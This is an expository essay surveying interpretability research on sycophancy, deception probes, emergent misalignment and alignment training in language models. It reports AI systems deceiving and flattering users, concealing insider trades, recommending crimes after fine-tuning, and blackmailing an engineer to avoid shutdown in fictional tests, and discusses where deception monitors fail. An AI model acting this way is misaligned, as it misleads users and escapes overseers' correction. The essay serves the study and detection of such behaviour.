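Dictionaries can also help people who test models, even if the model doesn't use the same categories. Suppose an inspector has 10,000 pictures of eggs and cubes and too little time to check the network's answer for each one. If the activations are similar within each of the four groups and clearly different between them, she can check fifty pictures from each group. She doesn't need to know whether the later layers use colour and shape or whole objects, just as a programmer can test one input of each type without reading the code.

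She does need the network to treat the members of each group alike. If nearly all the blue eggs in her collection are furry, the network may be recognising them by their fur. Her fifty blue eggs will then be a fair guide to the rest of the collection, but a poor guide to how the network will classify a smooth blue egg.

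## Sycophancy, deception and other labels for model behaviour

Researchers who test chatbots group many replies under one label, such as "sycophancy" (flattery of a user, or excessive agreement) or "deception", and count how often a model produces such replies in a few hundred test conversations. They then expect a similar rate in untested conversations, and often expect a remedy that works on the tested cases to work on the others. Both expectations depend on the model treating cases under the same label alike.

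### Outcomes and mechanisms

A chatbot might falsely tell a user that strong clinical evidence supports treating anxiety with a certain supplement. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) describes three ways this could happen. The model may have lacked accurate information and produced a plausible sentence. It may have had access to contrary evidence but agreed with what the user seemed to believe, because its training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective that the false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The claim and its effect on the user are the same in all three cases.

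Shi and colleagues count all three as deception, which they define as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. This definition groups cases by their outcome, whereas one based on mechanism would cover only cases that arise in the same way, for example those in which the model selects a false statement because it serves an objective.

The two sorts of label support different generalisations. Findings about how much money people lose after reading false health claims apply however the claims arose, just as findings about the effects of predators can apply to both spiders and sharks. Remedies are harder to generalise because they depend on why the model made the claim. Adding better medical texts to the training data would help a model that lacked the information, but would do little for one that already had it and agreed with the user anyway.

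Most researchers also define sycophancy by outcome. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that raises its probability for a claim from 0.7 to 0.95 when the user states an opinion without supporting evidence, and calls this sycophantic "regardless of what underlies it". But an opinion can be evidence, and a sensible adviser would adjust an estimate a little on hearing what a well-informed person thought. *BASIL* therefore compares the model's estimates with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed person's opinion, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. If the estimates were 60%, 70% and 80%, the first ten-point rise might be a reasonable response to evidence, while the second would come from the opinion being the user's.

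This control makes the label more precise without requiring anyone to examine the model's internals, but it does not show whether the extra ten points have the same cause in every conversation.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for such causes in the activations of several models. In one example, a user says she believes 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model answers 5, but answers 6 when asked neutrally, they call the reply sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, the reply is genuine agreement. Either reply may also contain praise, such as "You are brilliant".

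They computed a direction for each of the three behaviours, sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, by the difference in means, and compared the directions by cosine similarity. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The cosine between the praise direction and each of the other two stayed below 0.2 throughout.

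Steering gave similar results. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers, and changed the other behaviours by about one point at most. Steering praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by less than half a point. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points but also changed another behaviour by 7.9. Still, each behaviour could change while the others stayed nearly the same, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. A model trained to stop repeating users' mistakes may therefore still flatter them as much as before.

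Other researchers had already successfully steered "sycophancy" as a whole, which Vennemeyer and colleagues attribute to averaging. Suppose that agreement raises the first number of an activation by 1 and praise raises the second by 1. The difference in means for a set containing half of each is (0.5, 0.5), and adding this vector increases both behaviours. A vector computed from a mixture of agreement and replies in French would also increase both. So steering a whole category with a single vector is very weak evidence that its cases have a common mechanism.

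The separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement is harder to interpret than the separation between agreement and praise. By definition, the user's claim is false in sycophantic agreement and true in genuine agreement, so the difference between their directions may partly reflect whether the claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty. Someone who wants a model to stop agreeing with false claims but keep agreeing with true ones may only need the two kinds of agreement to respond to different directions.

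### Facts and opinions in two models

Even sycophantic agreement may need splitting. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving in on a fact from giving in on an opinion. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant takes a neutral position, and the user pushes back. The model under study then writes the next reply and either holds its position or gives in. For each model and type of conversation, Baez and colleagues kept 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it did not.

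They trained a probe on the activations for one type and tested it on the other. They scored the probes by AUC (area under the curve), the measure *AxBench* used for detection. Here, AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so a probe with an AUC of 0.61 ranks 39% of pairs in the wrong order.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
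|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on only one type recognised the other nearly as well, but in Llama it lost much of its accuracy. The steering vectors showed the same difference between the models. The cosine between the factual and opinion vectors was +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. This means that pushing the activation 10 units along the factual vector also moves it 8.4 units along the opinion vector in Gemma, but 1.1 units in the opposite direction in Llama.

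The effects on behaviour in Llama were less clear-cut than the cosine. Steering with the matching vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points and of opinion sycophancy by 59. Steering with the other type's vector changed them by 11 and 19 points, about half and a third as much, whereas a strict double dissociation requires each vector to leave the other behaviour unchanged. Baez and colleagues also suspect that the weak effect of the factual vector reflects accidental features of their data. Their split had some practical value, though. Using two separate vectors instead of one for both types reduced the lowest rates they could reach without spoiling the replies from 11% to 9% for factual sycophancy and from 14% to 7% for opinion sycophancy.

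Baez and colleagues also trained a single probe on a mixture of both types, and it scored 0.92 on each of them in Llama. The two types could still differ. If giving way on facts raises one number in the activation and giving way on opinions raises another, a probe that adds the two numbers will detect both. Similarly, a reliable test for jade can detect both jadeite and nephrite, although they are different minerals.

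Whether factual and opinion sycophancy are one thing depends on the model. The label covers replies from any model, but training may have produced one mechanism behind them in Gemma and two in Llama. An engineer who has made Gemma firmer about facts has some reason to expect it to be firmer about opinions too, but she would have much less reason to expect this with Llama. Similarly, what a BRAF mutation means to a doctor depends on the tissue. Nobody knows why the two models differ or which is typical. Each model also wrote its own replies, so part of the difference may come from how they word a concession.

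The names of the subtypes can also mislead. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that what they call sycophantic agreement is often called "opinion sycophancy", and their cases include sums with a right answer. Baez and colleagues use "opinion sycophancy" only where there is no right answer. A reader who combined findings from the two literatures because they share a name would commit the jingle fallacy.

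### One probe for deception or many

A general detector of deception would be useful to anyone who monitors a model, and researchers have tried to build one from probes. They usually give the model a simple statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then train a probe to tell the model's activations in the two cases apart. The end of the statement is left out so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

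Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* whether one such probe is enough. They wrote pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, for sixteen types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. They trained a probe on each pair and tested the probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies from the model Gemma 2 9B. They also tried many general wordings of the instructions.

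| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The standard instructions from earlier work | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | Its scores on 150 examples kept apart from the tests | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | Its score on the dataset itself | 0.797 |

The last figure is weaker evidence that deception is several things than it looks. Natarajan and colleagues say openly that they ran all the type-specific probes on each dataset and reported the best result. Even if the probes were equally good, some would do better than others on any given dataset by luck, so the best score will tend to overstate how good that probe is. If sixteen people each toss a fair coin ten times, the highest count will be nearly eight heads on average. The figure of 0.721 isn't inflated in this way, because that probe was tested on examples that weren't used to choose it.

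Natarajan and colleagues therefore made two further checks. They split each dataset in half at random, chose the best probe on one half and looked at how it ranked on the other. It came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice among sixteen. They also generated new examples of each type of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one for twelve of the sixteen types and was among the top three for eight, compared with two or three expected by chance. Some of the advantage of specific probes is evidently real, but neither check gives the mean AUC for probes chosen in advance, which is probably below 0.797.

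The largest gain came on questions about known facts that the model had been pressured to answer falsely. There the generic probe had an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because it usually scored honest replies higher than deceptive ones. The probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. In one case from this dataset, the model played a spokesperson for the aircraft maker Boeing and gave a truthful answer that could hurt the company. The generic probe marked the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may respond to departures from what a role calls for, such as a spokesperson telling the truth when they ought to be protecting the company.

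Some of the sixteen types of deception may be the same mechanism under different names (a jangle). The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores to the same replies, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The sixteen probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeiting. Deception in this model seems to be more than one thing and fewer than sixteen, but the number could change with another list of types or another model.

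### A system that deceives by coin toss

A probe can detect a deceptive mechanism only if one exists. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system without one, which tosses two coins. The first decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will make the illegal trade and will not admit it. Anyone who identifies deception from outputs alone will call these cases deception. But the coins are independent, and nothing in the system selects concealment for its effect on the user.

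An auditor who watched this system for a while could still predict that about a quarter of its future statements would combine a trade with concealment, because the tosses share a common rate. She would be wrong to treat the system as a schemer and expect it to conceal more when the profit was larger or less when the user already knew about the trade.

Shkolnikov tested the second of these expectations on two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had acted on a secret tip and had to report to a manager, Amy. In one version of the prompt, Amy already knew about the tip, and in the other she would learn of it only from the report. When she did not already know about the tip, the preference for a concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. Shkolnikov measured this preference from the probabilities the models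 gave each answer, so the random choice of words could not have produced it.

These models therefore differ from the coins in a way that matters for prediction, because whether the report could mislead its reader affected what they favoured. The effect was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. Much of the concealment also came from the prompt. Models given a concealment tactic along with a goal favoured concealment more than models given only the goal and a reason to conceal, by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

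One objection to the coin example is that a user who loses money doesn't care how the false report arose. The broad definition that Shi and colleagues use comes from a 2024 survey by Peter Park and colleagues, who were writing about risk, and Shkolnikov accepts that it can be useful for that purpose. A bank deciding whether a model may write to its customers needs to know how often the letters will mislead them, including by accident. The bank's estimate, like an insurer's average for a mixed class, holds while the mixture of causes stays the same, but may fail when the bank gives the model a new task or a sales target. Predicting what happens then requires knowing which mechanisms produced the misleading letters.

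### Emergent misalignment

Labels can also separate cases that belong together. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 answers to programming requests. The code in these answers had security holes that the answers didn't mention. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about matters unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

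Before this result, few people would have put insecure code and admiration for dictators in one category, because the first looks like a programming fault and the second like toxic speech. Different teams would have tested for them. The experiment gave a reason to connect them, since training that increased one also increased the other.

It also gave a reason to divide "insecure code". As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, models did not show the effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. The two insecure sets contained much the same code but differed in the apparent purpose of writing it. Sorting the training data only by whether the code was safe would have grouped together two sets with very different effects. However, when Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on each insecure set, the versions trained on teaching material gave misaligned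 answers at least as often as the others.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what connects the behaviours. They showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects has the same kind of effect as training on insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. One of the latents that became more active, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, was most active in ordinary text on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions give fewer. The increase in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from all the others.

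Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice about brakes, so making that character more prominent lowers the error on a training set of bad car advice. The same character is more likely to recommend robbing a bank. On this account the behaviours have a common cause, so a finding about one can carry over to another. Later work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises, adds that models learn the broad change because it is easier to learn than one confined to the subject of the examples.

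Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared the components that contribute to misaligned answers in three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In each copy they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how far each one pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing the output of a copy's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% after the medical training, from 51% to 13% after the financial training and from 42% to 11% after the sports training. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. These rates come from only nine prompts.

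All three copies came from the same original model, which can explain why the same heads were involved. This shared origin gives no reason to expect heads in the same positions to be involved in an unrelated model, where heads are numbered arbitrarily.

Other results count against treating emergent misalignment as a single condition. Wang and colleagues found that models misbehaved in different ways depending on their training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, although strengthening other latents could.

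The training method also affects how much misalignment appears. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. With LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added weights, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights. They also tried to prevent the effect by steering a model away from the misaligned direction while training it on bad medical advice. The rate rose from about 24% to about 50%, so a remedy that assumed one direction was responsible for all misalignment would have made this model worse.

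Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. Across four model families, such training made answers more extreme and each character's answers less consistent. Their hypothesis is compatible with a malicious character becoming more prominent, but it would also predict role-play failures unrelated to malice.

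It is unclear how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that many groups have reproduced emergent misalignment with different data and types of model. It also cites Julian Minder and colleagues, who object that training only on narrow data is a poor stand-in for a model's full training and recommend mixing in harmless examples. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments in which such mixing removed the misbehaviour on general tests but not on prompts that resembled the training data. A developer who tested such a model only with general questions would wrongly conclude that the training had done no harm.

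The behaviours now grouped under "misalignment" resemble a property cluster. Some of them are evidence of others, which their separate names did not suggest, and researchers partly understand why. But the strength of that evidence varies with the data, the model and the training method, so the behaviours have less in common than the single term suggests.

### When better test results don't carry over

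Bad behaviour spread from code to politics in these experiments, and good behaviour sometimes spreads as easily. Wang and colleagues used secure code to retrain a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 120 examples, almost none of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem found in earlier tests, where models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The direct remedy was to train Anthropic's model Claude on similar dilemmas in which it behaved well. According to Anthropic's companion post, *Teaching Claude why*, this significantly reduced blackmail in the test but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment that the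 training had not been designed around.

The test and the assessment were both supposed to measure whether the model was aligned. A psychologist would say that the training raised the test score without changing the construct (here, alignment), as when pupils practise old exam papers and learn little of the subject. The model learned something that applied to the training cases and the test, perhaps how to act in a certain kind of story, but not to much of the assessment. Before the training, a low rate of blackmail might have been some evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Afterwards it was much weaker evidence, because the training could have lowered the rate without changing any other behaviour.

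Other methods generalised better. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably improved alignment in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Anthropic also reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that its best methods taught the model to explain why some actions are better than others.

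It is risky to predict behaviour from "Claude's character", because some training improves behaviour mainly in cases like the ones trained on. The phrase suggests a stable disposition that appears in all sorts of situations, and evidence for such a disposition has to come from situations unlike those in the training.

How far a model generalises from examples can also depend on what it has read before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples adopted different values if the earlier documents differed. Goodman's point about respects of similarity applies here too, since the examples were alike in several respects and the documents influenced which of these the models carried over to new cases.

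### Stories about misbehaving machines

Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of writing about dangerous AI, from novels to research papers. Some researchers worry that this writing could lead a model to behave like the AI systems it describes. This would resemble looping, in which a description changes the people it describes, and some findings about "AI deception" would then be partly caused by earlier writing on the subject.

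OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the effect of training a model on documents about misaligned AI during midtraining, a stage between its original training on general text and its later training as an assistant. Cameron Tice and colleagues had prepared the documents. The model then did worse in alignment tests that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in step-by-step reasoning. The effect did not extend to more realistic tests of the model as a chatbot and as an agent, where documents about well-behaved AI led to much the same scores as documents about misaligned AI.

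OpenAI calls these early negative results, and they concern one model. They fit poorly with Anthropic's success with admirable stories, but the two companies used different documents, models and tests, any of which may explain the disagreement. There is reasonable evidence that text about AI can change a model's behaviour, but no good basis yet for predicting how long the change will last.

The form of a text may matter as much as its subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for the documents in which misaligned characters originate. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same content did. The label "text about misbehaviour" therefore covers documents that affect a model differently, even when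 they have the same content.

### Probes that transfer better one way

Many arguments about whether a label covers one thing rest on probe transfer, in which a probe trained on some cases also detects others. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gives a reason for caution by comparing cases in which Llama-3.1-70B misled someone because it was instructed to with cases in which it only had an incentive to. Most research on deception uses instructed cases, although people worry mostly about spontaneous ones.

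The directions for the two settings had a cosine of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for directions chosen at random. The cosine would be exactly 0.5 if each direction were the sum of a shared part and an equally long part specific to its setting, with all three parts at right angles to one another. Real models are more complicated, but this example shows how two sorts of deception can be related without being the same.

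Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, but the best AUC for probes trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918. A researcher who ran only the first test might have concluded that the two are the same. When used to distinguish inventing a falsehood from leaving out the truth, a probe trained on instructed cases identified only 16% of the spontaneous inventions.

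The shared part can explain this. Instructed deception may leave a strong trace of its own, and a probe trained on instructed cases will use that trace because it works so well there. Spontaneous cases lack this trace, so the probe does worse on them. A probe trained on spontaneous cases has to rely on the shared part, which is present in both. Luikham offers a similar explanation and adds that the labels for the spontaneous cases were less exact, which may have kept the probes from depending on peculiarities of the setting.

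Steering mostly transferred better the other way, from instructed to spontaneous cases. On prompts that gave the model only an incentive, its answers averaged 6 on a judge's 0-to-100 scale for invention. Adding the direction from instructed cases raised the average to 85, while adding the one from spontaneous cases raised it only to 46. The best steering directions came from the last word of the prompt, where a probe could hardly detect whether spontaneous deception was about to follow.

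A probe can also transfer from one set of cases to another for reasons unconnected with deception. Earlier probes often marked fiction and role-play as deceptive. A probe that only separates invented content from reported fact would do well on any two collections of lies made up of inventions, whatever led to the lies. It would miss a report that misleads by leaving something out. Even when a probe responds to something that two sets of cases share, steering may work through something else. A developer who wants to know whether a remedy for instructed deception also reduces spontaneous deception has to try it on both.
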